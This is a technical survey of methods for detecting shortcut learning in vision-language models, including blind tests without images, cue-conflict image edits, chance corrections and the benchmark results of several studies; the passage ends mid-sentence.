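# Behavioural probes for shortcut learning in vision-language models, compared with ablation and attribution

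## What a shortcut is and what each method asks

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text, or a score for how well the two match. People use VLMs to answer questions about photographs, read charts and documents and, with some additions, control robots. A VLM can answer a question about an image correctly while relying on something other than the evidence in the image, such as the wording of the question, the usual look of a scene or a fact memorised in training. Researchers call this shortcut learning. They test for it by changing the image or the question and recording how the answer changes, or by examining the computation inside the network.

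Leg counting gives a simple example. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 197 pairs of pictures. Each pair had a normal picture and an edited version with a different correct count, such as an ostrich with two legs and an ostrich with three. The model was asked the same question about both, for instance "How many legs does this animal have?" It gave the right count for 138 normal pictures and 6 edited ones. For 131 of those 138 normal pictures, it gave the same answer to the edited version, so its correct answers depended little on the legs in the picture.

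The edited pictures come from VLMBias, a set of test questions that Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Vision Language Models are Biased*. They tested five of the strongest commercial models of early 2025, and all five answered every question about 66 unmodified pictures correctly. On the edited pictures the models averaged 17% accuracy, so the fault was not limited to small models.

### From pixels and words to an answer

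A VLM that writes text usually has three parts. An image encoder divides the picture into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A connecting layer converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words, so the picture becomes a series of "image tokens" next to the tokens of the question. The language model processes both together, layer by layer, and then scores every possible next token. These scores determine the next piece of the answer. The vectors that pass between the layers are the model's activations.

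In many of these systems, as Vo and colleagues point out, the language model learned from text alone before its developers attached an image encoder. Other developers mix text and images from an early stage of training. In both designs, the model has learned from a great deal of text about birds and their legs before it receives the picture. Its language prior is the answer it favours from the text alone, before it uses the image.

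Dual encoders such as OpenAI's CLIP instead use separate encoders to turn the image and the caption into one vector each, and the similarity of the two vectors is the score. Training raises the similarity of matching images and captions and lowers it for mismatched ones.

### Why correct answers do not settle which cue the model uses

Training adjusts a network until its outputs match the recorded answers, but it does not directly constrain how the network produces those outputs. A cue is any feature of the input that could help predict the answer. When several cues predict the answer equally well, the recorded answers do not determine which one the network uses.

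*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a toy task of telling stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fitted these pictures, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or location. A simple network learned the location rule. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer matched the category. Testing only on pictures with the old arrangement could not have exposed the problem, because all three rules give the same answers on them.

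Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that succeeds on data like the training data but fails on data that differ from them systematically. For VLMs it is more convenient to apply the word to the cue, so here a shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in the training or test data but is not the evidence the task is meant to require. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the definition depends on somebody's intention, since nothing in the star pictures marks location as the wrong cue. In practice the intention is often clear. Geirhos and colleagues cite a pneumonia-detection network that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, in part from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's rate of pneumonia. It performed poorly on scans from new hospitals.

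Dual encoders can have the same problem. In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues added meaningless matching identifiers to images and their captions. A model can lower its training error by using these identifiers to pair images with captions, without representing the rest of the scene. The researchers trained CLIP further on these data and trained a smaller model from scratch, and both mainly learned the identifiers. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce shortcuts, but not how often it does so with ordinary data, because an artificial marker is an easier cue than most in real photographs.

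### Early models that answered from the question

Researchers documented the problem early in visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering free-form questions about photographs. A basic VQA model of the mid-2010s turned the image into one vector and the question into another, multiplied the two element by element, and passed the result to a classifier that chose among the 1,000 most frequent training answers.

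*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reported that a model given only the questions reached 48% accuracy on the standard dataset of the time, against 60% for the best model with images. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" was right 87% of the time, because the question writers could see the picture and asked about a clock tower, for example, only when there was one.

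Goyal and colleagues then had annotators look for a second, similar image that would change the answer to each question. Models trained on the old data scored between 6 and 7 percentage points lower on the new, balanced dataset. The question-only model's score fell by about as much, which suggests that most of the drop was in the part of the score that models could get from the question alone.

Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, made a harsher test, VQA-CP (for "changing priors"), by re-sorting the same data so that the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. For example, the usual answer to "What color" might be "white" in training and "black" in the test. The accuracy of the best existing model they tried fell from 60% to 36%, and all the others fell sharply too. The drop shows that the models relied on which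 answers were common in training. It is a poor measure of how much they did so in normal conditions, because the test penalises even a slight leaning towards the usual answer. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) still reports language-prior shortcuts in recent open VLMs.

### Shortcuts in the text, in the image and in the pairing

VQA-CP varies one cue, the type of question. *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2022) introduces VQA-VS (for "varying shortcuts"), a benchmark that covers nine cues in three families.

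Four of the nine shortcuts are in the text: the question type, a keyword, a pair of keywords, and a question type together with a keyword. For example, the word "grass" predicts the answer "green", and "what color" together with "banana" predicts "yellow". Two are in the image: a key object and a pair of objects. A patch of grass in the picture predicts "green", whether or not the question mentions grass. The remaining three need both text and image, because they combine an object with the question type, with a keyword, or with both. When the question starts with "what sport is" and the picture contains a racket, the predicted answer is "tennis". A racket is fair evidence of tennis and is misleading only when the game is badminton.

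To find the keyword that matters in a given example, Si and colleagues computed the mutual information between each word *w* of the question and the answer *a*:

$$MI(w,a)=\log\frac{f(w,a)}{f(w)\,f(a)/K}$$

Here *f* counts the examples that contain the word, the answer or both, and *K* is the number of examples in the dataset. The denominator is the expected number of joint occurrences if the word and answer were unrelated. The keyword is the word with the highest value, and a similar calculation picks the key object. The researchers then grouped the examples that shared a cue and kept the groups in which a few answers dominated. From those groups, they collected the examples with rare answers, such as a banana that is not yellow, into a separate test set for each of the nine shortcuts.

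Every model tested did worse on all nine sets of VQA-VS than on ordinary test questions. LXMERT, the strongest, scored 72% on ordinary questions, 36% on the set for question type and 38% on the set for key objects. The last two figures are not independent, since 79% of the questions in the question-type set are also in the key-object set. Rare answers may also be harder for reasons unrelated to any shortcut. The result for LMH, a training method designed to counter the question-type shortcut, is clearer. LMH raised one model's accuracy on VQA-CP from 42% to 52% but slightly lowered that model's average over the nine sets, so a model that passes a test for one shortcut may still depend on others. Later studies, which *PragMatch* (2026) surveys briefly, have added writing style and image backgrounds to the list of cues.

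### Four claims about a cue

The statement that a model "has a shortcut" can mean several things, and each needs its own evidence:

- The cue is present in the data. It predicts the answer across the examples, as "What sport is" predicts "tennis". Counting establishes this, without running any model.
- The cue is encoded. Someone can recover it from the model's activations.
- The cue is used. The answer changes, or errors grow, when the cue changes and everything else relevant stays fixed. The size of this effect is the model's reliance on the cue.
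- The cue is necessary. Without it, the model does not reach that answer.

A cue can be present in the data without influencing a particular model. A model may also rely on a cue learned in earlier training, even when that cue does not predict the answer in the test set. For example, the familiar number of legs is always wrong in VLMBias's edited pictures, but the models still give it as their answer.

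A model can encode proper evidence without using it, just as it can with a shortcut. Zhou and colleagues trained small neural classifiers to predict the count from Qwen2.5-VL-3B's activations. They then looked at the edited pictures for which the model had given the familiar count, such as "two" when a third leg had been added. For about half of these pictures, a classifier at some middle layer gave the true count a probability above 50%.

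They tested whether the model uses the information by copying an activation from its run on the edited picture into its run on the normal one. Copying from a middle layer barely changed the model's preference between the two counts, while copying from a late layer shifted it towards the count in the edited picture. They copied only the activation at the last token of the prompt, so the test does not cover information held elsewhere, such as at the image tokens.

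A model can also use a cue that isn't necessary for its answer. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from their edited pictures, the share of answers that matched the familiar but wrong expectation fell from 76% to 35%. The background contributed to these errors, but many still occurred without it.

### Which claim each method addresses

Behavioural probes change the input and observe only the output, so they test whether the model uses a cue and, when they remove the cue entirely, whether it is necessary. They need no access to the network's internals, but they need a matched control, which is a second change that disturbs the input about as much but leaves the suspected cue harmless.

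A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. It can show that the model encodes a cue but not that the model uses it, as *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision–Language Models* (2026) points out. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) describes classifiers of this general kind that took shortcuts themselves, reading the colour of an image patch without identifying the object.

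Internal ablation disables or replaces part of the network's computation to test whether the model uses or needs that part for its answer. The result is evidence about the model's use of a cue only if separate evidence shows that the ablated part carries the cue and little else.

Attribution estimates what the model used to produce a single output by assigning each pixel, image region or word a share of the responsibility for it. Different formulas can divide the responsibility differently, so a high share for the background is a reason to test whether changing the background changes the output.

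In the literature, "probe" can mean a trained classifier, as it does for Zhou and colleagues, or a set of test questions. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) use the second sense in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* when they call an earlier test a "textual-prior probe". In this report, "behavioural probe" always means a test on inputs and outputs. A classifier on activations is called a "linear probe", or an "MLP probe" if it is a small neural network (a multilayer perceptron).

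The term "ablation" is more ambiguous. Singla and colleagues withhold the image from a trained model and call this a "no-image ablation", and *PragMatch* uses "modality ablation" for the same kind of change. Goyal and colleagues use "language-only ablation" for a separate model trained without images, which measures what the questions in a dataset reveal about the answers but does not directly show how another model works. None of these methods disables part of a trained network, so the sections below use "ablation" only in the term "internal ablation", which means doing exactly that. A test that omits the relevant image, blanks it or replaces it with an unrelated one is called a blind test, and taking away part of an image is called removal or masking.

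## Taking the image away

A blind test gives a model the question without the relevant image. If the model still answers correctly, it did not need the image.

### What each variant holds fixed

Researchers can omit the image or replace it. Every option removes the visual evidence but also changes something else.

| What replaces the image | What stays the same | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
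| Nothing | The wording of the question | The image tokens disappear, and a phrase such as "in this image" refers to nothing |
| A blank picture | The wording and the number of image tokens | The picture has no objects or edges, and the model may recognise it as blank |
| Random noise | The wording, the number of tokens and some variation between pixels | The picture resembles nothing in ordinary training data |
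| A real image from another field | All of these, plus ordinary objects and textures | The mismatch with the question is easy to detect |
| A real image of the same kind | All of these, plus the usual look of such images | The new image may happen to support the original answer |

These side effects matter most when accuracy falls, because the model may have lost evidence it was using or may have handled an unfamiliar input badly. A correct answer is easier to interpret, because the model gave it without the visual evidence.

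In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) used three of the substitutes: an all-black image, a real image of the same kind and a real image from another field. An image of the same kind is the closest match to the original, but responses to it are harder to score. Two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 cases with such images, compared with 13 of 140 with all-black ones.

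Researchers also use blank images to check linear probes and steering. Unfamiliar input is equally a problem when they mask part of an image or remove the instruction given to a robot.

### Swapping in the image from another example

In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) made an early case for swapping an input, instead of removing it, to test whether a model that takes two inputs, such as an image and a question, relies on both. If researchers delete the image and the answer stays the same, the model may be ignoring images, or it may be reacting arbitrarily to an input unlike any in its training.

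The Counterfactual Attentiveness Test (CAT) first runs the model on the original pairs. It sets aside the examples where the model already gives the answer expected for an unrelated pair, such as "no answer". For the rest, it replaces the image with one from a random example in the same dataset and records how often the answer changes. The researchers averaged the results over five random replacements per example. They also ran the test keeping the image and swapping the text.

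Elazar and colleagues applied CAT to two early VLMs, BLIP and ViLT. On VQA v2, the balanced dataset of Goyal and colleagues, BLIP changed 65% of its answers when the image changed and 90% when the question changed. ViLT's figures were almost the same. A higher score on this metric means a stronger response to the part that changed, so these figures suggest that the models were more attentive to text, although Elazar and colleagues write that they were more attentive to images. On NLVR2, where the model judges whether a statement is true of two photographs, both models changed at least 93% of their answers whichever part changed.

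BLIP kept about 35% of its VQA answers when it received a random image. The researchers checked 25 image swaps by hand and found 4 in which the original answer was still correct for the new image, mainly because the answer to a yes/no question was still "no". If that 16% rate applied to the whole dataset, it would account for nearly half of the unchanged answers, but 25 cases are too few for a good estimate.

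Random swaps work less well when the examples resemble each other. The team dropped one text dataset, built from image captions, because only 70% of its random pairs had the expected label. Chest X-rays carry the same risk, since two normal scans support many of the same answers.

A model can also pass CAT by using a different shortcut. Elazar and colleagues describe a text model that only checks whether two passages share words. Random passages seldom share words, so the model's answer changes nearly every time. A VLM that only checked whether the picture contains an object named in the question could pass the same way.

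### Frontier models on six benchmarks

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, ran the simplest variant, with no image at all, on GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They used three general benchmarks (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME) and three medical or biological ones (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM). Each model received every question with its images or video frames and again without them. The prompt was the same both times, so nothing told the model that an image was missing. The researchers then computed a "mirage score":

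$$\text{mirage score}=\frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}\times 100\%$$

On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without images. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks towards the top. For every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy gained by adding them.

The models often described pictures they had not received, which the researchers call a mirage. They measured this by asking 200 open-ended questions, such as what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray", without sending any images. Averaged across question categories, every model tested answered confidently more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, gave the number of a Texas licence plate. The researchers counted any response that neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty,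 so the rate may include some answers that described nothing visual. Even so, these responses show that visual detail in a model's explanation is weak evidence that it used the picture.

The team also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with all the images removed. On a held-out test set, it beat every frontier model in the comparison and the average radiologist by more than 10%. The base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the questions during pretraining.

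This result shows that the text of ReXVQA questions predicts their answers well, but not that GPT-5.1 or any other model uses the same textual patterns. The comparison with radiologists is also uneven, because the small model was trained on 100,000 questions in the style of the test.

### Correcting for chance

The mirage score does not correct for lucky guesses. The version of VQA-RAD that Asadi and colleagues used consists of yes/no questions, on which random guessing gives 50% accuracy. A model that scores 80% with images and guesses at random without them therefore has a mirage score of 63%, even though all its above-chance accuracy comes from the images. Because images can add at most 50 points to the accuracy from guessing, blind accuracy is almost certain to exceed the gain from images on yes/no questions.

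MicroVQA gives a worked example. Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues (2025), in *MicroVQA*, assembled 1,042 multiple-choice questions that biologists had written about microscope images. GPT-5.1 answered 456 of them correctly without the images (43.8%) and scored 61.5% with them, which gives a ratio of 0.71. With five options, random guessing would score 20%. Subtracting this from both figures gives the share of above-chance accuracy that remains:

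$$\frac{43.8-20}{61.5-20}=0.57$$

Some questions have fewer than five options, and Burgess and colleagues give chance accuracy as 22.0%, which lowers the ratio to 0.55. GPT-5.1 therefore kept more than half of its above-chance accuracy on MicroVQA without the images.

The correction takes another form when the question is how much of a benchmark the text alone can answer. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the answers from the text and picks at random on the rest. With chance level *c*, its blind accuracy is *A* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*, so

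$$k=\frac{A-c}{1-c}$$

In *Watch Before You Answer*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on three video benchmarks without the video or subtitles. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 58% on VideoMME (chance 25%), 61% on VideoMMMU (chance 10%) and 63% on the multiple-choice part of MMVU (chance 20%). Claude Opus 4.6 scored 51%, 53% and 61% on the same benchmarks. The researchers conclude that 40–60% of the questions in such benchmarks can be answered from text alone. On the simple assumption above, Gemini 3.1 Pro could answer 44% of VideoMME questions from text alone, instead of 58%.

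The older GPT-4o scored 47%, 39% and 47% on the same tests, so the newer models do better without the video. VideoMME's designers had tried to remove questions that the leading model of the time could answer from text, but such a filter becomes less effective as models improve.

### Clues in the answer options

Models can answer some questions correctly without the image because ordinary knowledge is enough. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a question about what a person descending a cliff relies on for support, where "a rope" is the obvious answer. In other cases, the wrong options are easy to reject. When a question asks where someone is pouring cooking oil, "into the wok" is more plausible than "onto the floor".

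When Burgess and colleagues built MicroVQA, they first used a language model with a standard prompt to turn biologists' questions and answers into multiple-choice items. Three leading models scored 82–88% on these items without the images and 85–91% with them. The correct option was on average about twice as long as the wrong ones, and many wrong options were too vague or biologically implausible.

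The team then rewrote the items in two stages. The first made them follow the rules for writing medical exams. In the second, one language model answered an item without the image and explained how, and another rewrote the item to defeat that strategy. This continued until GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each failed the item in two attempts without the image. If an item never reached this point, the team kept its earlier version.

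On the finished MicroVQA benchmark, OpenAI's o1 scored 53% with the images and 49% without them. Given only the answer options, it scored 38%, well above the 22% expected by chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 44% from the options alone and 46% when it also had the question. Scores without the images therefore depend on how the options are written as well as on knowledge of biology.

The order of the options can also affect accuracy. If the correct option is always third of five, a model that always picks the third scores 100% without the image. Making open-ended counting questions multiple-choice with this layout could raise accuracy a lot even if the model counts no better. Researchers can check for this by reordering the options. When Zhang and colleagues did so with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 97% of the results agreed across orders, so position explains little of what they found.

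### How the prompt changes the result

Asadi and colleagues found that accuracy without images depends heavily on the prompt. They repeated their image-free test of GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro, this time telling the model that the image had been removed and asking it to make its best guess and write down its reason. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy was higher with the original prompt in 23 subjects, higher with the guessing prompt in 5, and equal in 2.

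The researchers suggest that the model works in two different ways. When told to guess, it reasons cautiously from what the question states. When it responds as though it had an image, it also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark. They acknowledge that they inferred this from the answers without examining the network. The added text reports a missing image, asks for a guess and requests a reason. The experiment covers one model and one wording, so it can't show which of these three lowered the accuracy.

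Including the benchmark's name in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's blind accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, possibly because its training data included the benchmarks or similar questions. A common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence led most models to answer the 200 open-ended questions confidently 90–100% of the time. The models detected missing images more often in their public chat interfaces, but most of that difference disappeared when a line stated that the message had one attachment.

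A blind score therefore depends on both the model and the prompt. Studies often use different prompts, which makes comparisons between them unreliable. Burgess and colleagues, for instance, told their models to ignore any mention of an image and try their best. To isolate the effect of the image, researchers should use the same prompt with and without it. To find out how much of a benchmark can be answered from the text alone, they should try several prompts and take the highest score, because a low score may only mean that the prompt discouraged the model from answering.

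### Why models answer about a missing image

Ahmed and colleagues, writing in October 2026, trace the behaviour to the way developers train VLMs. Training lowers a loss, a measure of how little probability the model gives to the recorded answer. Let *A* be the answer, *V* the image and *Q* the question. The researchers show that the best model that uses the image and the best model that ignores it differ in average loss by exactly

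$$I(A;V\mid Q)=H(A\mid Q)-H(A\mid Q,V)$$

Here *H* is entropy, the uncertainty about the answer given what follows the bar. The difference is the information the image adds once the question is known. If the question nearly determines the answer, this difference is small, and training does little to favour a model that uses the image. Across the ten fields studied, images raised accuracy by between 1 and 77 percentage points, so the argument applies much more strongly to some kinds of question than to others.

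The second part of their account concerns the invented images. Ordinary training data contain no examples with a missing or mismatched image, so the loss does not constrain what the model does with one. The researchers suppose that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that usually accompany such a question:

$$p(a\mid q,\varnothing)=\int p(a\mid q,v)\,\hat p(v\mid q)\,dv$$

The left side is the probability of answer *a* to question *q* with no image, and *p̂*(*v* | *q*) is how likely image *v* is for that question, based on the training data. Statisticians call replacing a missing value with a likely one imputation. Imputation would explain why the invented findings are often alarming, since people tend to collect and ask about medical images that show something wrong. When Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times from each of five kinds of missing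 medical image, it reported diseases more often overall than normal findings. But they had told the model that one image was attached and that it had to give a diagnosis.

Ahmed and colleagues then trained ten open models to decline when the image was blank or wrong. The rate of unsupported answers in such cases fell from 45–88% before training to 3–18% afterwards. The trained models no longer answered when the image was blank, and most of the remaining failures involved a wrong image of the same kind as the correct one. However, they sometimes refused valid images too, at rates between 3.5% and 25% across four training runs of one model.

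The training's success is consistent with the claim that ordinary data leave this behaviour unconstrained. It does not show that the original models average over likely images, which is still an assumption, and the account does not explain why telling a model to guess lowers its accuracy. Learning to decline also does not remove a shortcut, because a model can reliably refuse blank images and still answer from its language prior whenever a suitable image is present.

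### Questions the model could have guessed

Burgess and colleagues argue that a model may still use the image on a question it can answer without it. Their example is a question about the colour of grass in a picture. A model without the picture will probably answer "green" and will usually be right. But the grass could be brown, so the question does require the image, and a model that has the picture may well use it. In the terms of the previous section, the image is not necessary for the answer "green", even if the model uses it.

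Total scores do not show how many questions a model answers correctly both with and without the image. GPT-5.1 answered 456 MicroVQA questions correctly without images and about 641 with them. All 456 could be among the 641, or as few as 55. To find the actual overlap, researchers have to compare the two answers to each question. Even when the answers match, this does not show that the model ignored the image.

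Burgess and colleagues also argue that a blind test reveals little about the questions a model gets wrong. They had three biomedical experts study 30 errors by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the experts attributed half of them mainly to misreading the image. The team concludes from this that the unsolved questions do test vision. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the experts relied on the model's written reasoning, and Asadi and colleagues show that a model can write descriptions of an image it was never given. The argument also only supports keeping a guessable question in a benchmark. It doesn't show that any particular model used the image to answer it.

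### Deleting the questions that models answer blind

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a procedure for comparing models only on visual questions. It runs every model without images, deletes each question that at least one of them answers correctly, and tests all the models on the remaining questions with images. With GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, it left about a quarter of each benchmark.

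| Benchmark | Questions left | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

The MMMU-Pro results are good evidence that the models use images. All three failed the remaining 428 questions without the images but answered at least two-thirds of them correctly with the images. On MicroVQA, the two Gemini models scored at about chance, and GPT-5.1 scored lower, getting about 37 of the 240 questions right when random guessing would give about 50.

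A score below chance is a sign that the deletion selects questions on which the language prior is wrong. If a model ignored images and always gave the same answer to the same question, B-Clean would delete every question it got right, and the model would score 0% on the rest. A model that picked at random each time would still score 20% on five-option questions. Real models' answers vary somewhat between runs, so a model that relied heavily on its prior would score between 0% and 20%, as GPT-5.1 did.

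MicroVQA had already rewritten its items until two language models failed them without the image, which favours wrong options that appeal to language models. B-Clean then kept only the items on which three more models had chosen a wrong option. Like VQA-CP, the resulting test penalises the usual answer and is harsher than a neutral test of vision.

B-Clean also discards many questions on which the image mattered. If three models guessed at random on five-option questions, at least one would be right on 49% of them (1 − 0.8³), and the procedure would delete all of those. Published figures for GPT-5.1 suggest a large loss, provided that its answers with images were the same in both evaluations. About 604 of its 641 correct answers with images were on deleted questions, but it had answered only 456 questions correctly without images. GPT-5.1 therefore needed the image to answer at least 148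 of the deleted questions correctly, and these were deleted because a Gemini model had answered them correctly without it. They make up at least 80% of the questions on which the image turned a wrong answer from GPT-5.1 into a right one.

Asadi and colleagues say the cleaned scores are only for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning. They also report that the ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks. Both changes were swaps between GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose cleaned scores differed by about 5 questions on MMMU-Pro and 10 on MedXpertQA-MM, so neither swap is strong evidence that one model uses images better than the other.

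The low MicroVQA scores may reflect a wrong prior, but they could also come from questions with very fine visual detail or a faulty answer key. Such questions remain after the deletion because models tend to miss them with or without the image. Comparing GPT-5.1's wrong answers with and without the image would help separate these cases. If it chose the same wrong option both times, a wrong prior is the more likely explanation. If it switched to a different wrong option more often than it does between repeated blind runs, the image affected the answer but did not lead the model to the right one.

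## Editing the image so that one cue points to the wrong answer

A blind test measures how much a model can answer without the image, but not which cues it uses when it has one. In a cue-conflict test, researchers edit the image so that one cue suggests a wrong answer while the rest of the picture supports the right one. If the model then gives that wrong answer more often than it does after a comparable harmless change, it relies on the cue.

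### From a suspected cue to a measure of reliance

The design has four steps:

1. Name the cue. A kitchen, for example, suggests a microwave.
2. Edit the image so that the cue and the correct answer disagree. If the researcher erases the microwave and leaves the kitchen, the correct answer to "Is there a microwave?" becomes "no".
3. Make a matched control. Here the researcher can keep the same edited picture and ask about an elephant. The correct answer is again "no", but nothing in a kitchen suggests an elephant.
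4. Subtract the error rate in the control from the error rate under the misleading edit.

In symbols, a model's reliance on the cue is

$$R=\Pr\left[\hat y(x^{\neq})\neq y^{\neq}\right]-\Pr\left[\hat y(x^{=})\neq y^{=}\right]$$

Here *x*^≠ is the input with the misleading edit and *x*^= is the control input. For each input, *ŷ* is the model's answer and *y* is the correct answer.

Suppose a model looks at 100 edited kitchen images and reports a microwave in 35 of them and an elephant in 5. Its reliance on the kitchen is 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30. A second model also reports 35 microwaves, but it reports 30 elephants, so its reliance is only 0.05. Most of the second model's errors come from answering "yes" too often. Without the elephant control, the two models would appear to rely on the kitchen equally.

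The measured reliance on a cue depends on the choice of control. For example, a model might err on 20% of pictures with no text, 10% of pictures with a caption that agrees with the picture and 40% of pictures with a caption that contradicts it. Its reliance on captions, measured as the increase in error rate over the control, is 0.20 if the control has no text and 0.30 if the control has an agreeing caption, because an agreeing caption lowers the error rate. Scores for different models are comparable only if they use the same control.

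### Erasing objects and pasting text

In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) used this design on open VLMs with questions of the form "Is there a [object] in the image?". They edited 100 photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with objects outlined by annotators. For each kind of object, the scene-context cue consisted of the five other kinds that appear alongside it most often relative to chance.

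| Cue | Misleading edit | Matched control |
|---|---|---|
| Scene context | Erase every labelled example of the object and leave its companions | Keep the same edited picture and ask about an unrelated absent object |
| Text that denies an object | Paste in a sentence saying that a visible object is absent | Paste in a sentence saying that it is present |
| Text that names an object | Paste in a word for an absent object, like a sticker | Paste in a word for the object that is present |

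An inpainting model erased objects by filling the holes they left with plausible background. Each answer's score was the probability that the vision-language model gave to the wrong option. Counting plain yes/no answers instead ranked 30 models in almost the same order, so the method also works on models that return only text.

The wording and look of the pasted text strongly affected the results. Full sentences misled many models more than a bare label did. For six models, a new caption design changed the answer 1.6 to 2.3 times as often as predicted from one earlier design, so the researchers averaged over four designs. The sample of 100 photographs also limits precision. For scene context, the typical standard error of a model's score was about half the spread between models, so small differences between models mean little.

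### Predicting failures on other images

A model's responses to edited pictures might not reflect how it behaves in ordinary use. Mohammad and Younis therefore checked whether reliance predicts failures on unedited pictures. They used Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when the order is the same.

SCAM is a set of 1,162 photographs of objects with a physical sticker or sign that names something else. A model's score for reliance on a pasted word predicted how much these stickers and signs raised its rate of false "yes" answers. The correlation was 0.76 across 30 models and 0.93 across nine models that were not used to design the score. This is the researchers' best evidence because they fixed the predictions before running the models on SCAM. The 0.93 is still imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.58 to 1.00, and six of the nine models share one architecture.

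Reliance on scene context also predicted hallucination, which here means reporting an object that is not in the image. Across 18 models, reliance correlated at 0.78 with hallucination on 558 questions about plausible but absent objects in unedited COCO photographs. A model's general tendency to answer "yes" correlated at only 0.53, and reliance remained a good predictor (0.77) after the researchers controlled for that tendency. They had developed the reliance score on these same 18 models.

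The third check, on DASH-B, was less favourable. DASH-B contains web images chosen because they lead VLMs to report absent objects. Across 30 models, the tendency to answer "yes" predicted failure better than reliance did (0.70 against 0.59). Among the nine held-out models, controlling for that tendency reduced the correlation for reliance from 0.80 to −0.03, although such an estimate is unreliable with so few models.

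A model's reliance on one cue was a poor predictor of its reliance on another. The correlation between reliance on denying text and reliance on scene context was −0.34, with an interval that includes zero. The models most misled by denying sentences tended to be the least misled by SCAM's stickers (−0.50), even though both cues are text. The form of the answer also mattered, since reliance measured with yes/no questions did not predict which models stickers would mislead when the task was to name the object in free text (−0.02). A single score for "shortcut reliance" would therefore leave out most of what a user needs to know.

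### Choosing a model for a new set of images

Mohammad and Younis then used reliance to choose between models. For one cue, their Shift-Reliance Alignment (SRA) score is

$$\hat{E}=E_0+R\,d$$

*E*₀ is the model's error on ordinary source questions, *R* is its reliance on the cue, and *d* is the share of questions in the new setting on which the cue misleads. Suppose model A has *E*₀ = 0.05 and *R* = 0.30, and model B has *E*₀ = 0.10 and *R* = 0.10. Model A has the lower predicted error until *d* reaches 0.25, where the two are equal. At *d* = 0.8, the predicted error is 0.29 for A and 0.18 for B, so B is the better choice. With several cues, the score adds one term for each and assumes that their effects do not interact.

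A separate detector estimates *d* on the new images, for instance by checking whether the object in the question seems to be missing. The method never runs the candidate models on these images. The researchers corrected the detector's estimate using error rates measured on 650 to 1,200 labelled photographs.

They registered their predictions in advance and tested them with 21 candidate models on new photographs from two other collections, Objects365 and OpenImages. The scene pointed to the wrong answer on 80% of the questions. Selecting by ordinary error gave InternVL3-14B, which was wrong 30.4% of the time, while selecting by SRA gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was wrong 18.8% of the time.

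That is a large improvement, but it comes from the same switch between two models on all eight test sets. A much simpler rule also selects Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It picks the model with the fewest false "yes" answers on the hardest part of POPE, an older hallucination benchmark. The evidence for preferring SRA to this rule comes from a wider set of comparisons that the researchers analysed afterwards. Over 78 test sets, the error of SRA's choice averaged 2.2 percentage points more than the best candidate's, compared with 4.4 points more for the simple rule.

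The prediction failed on new COCO photographs. SRA again switched to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but the two choices had nearly the same error (6.4% and 6.6%). In a later analysis, the researchers traced this to the questions. All 21 models correctly answered about 70% of COCO's supposedly misleading questions, compared with 31% on OpenImages and 35–41% on Objects365. The SRA score predicted an average error of 35% across the candidates on the new COCO images, but the actual average was 8%. Scores from edited pictures can therefore rank models without giving a usable estimate of how often the models will fail on real pictures.

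To test selection methods more systematically, Mohammad and Younis built CueDial. It is a benchmark of yes/no questions in which the experimenter sets the share *d* of misleading ones, from none to half. Half of the correct answers are always "yes", so the balance of answers does not change with *d*. A model's expected error is
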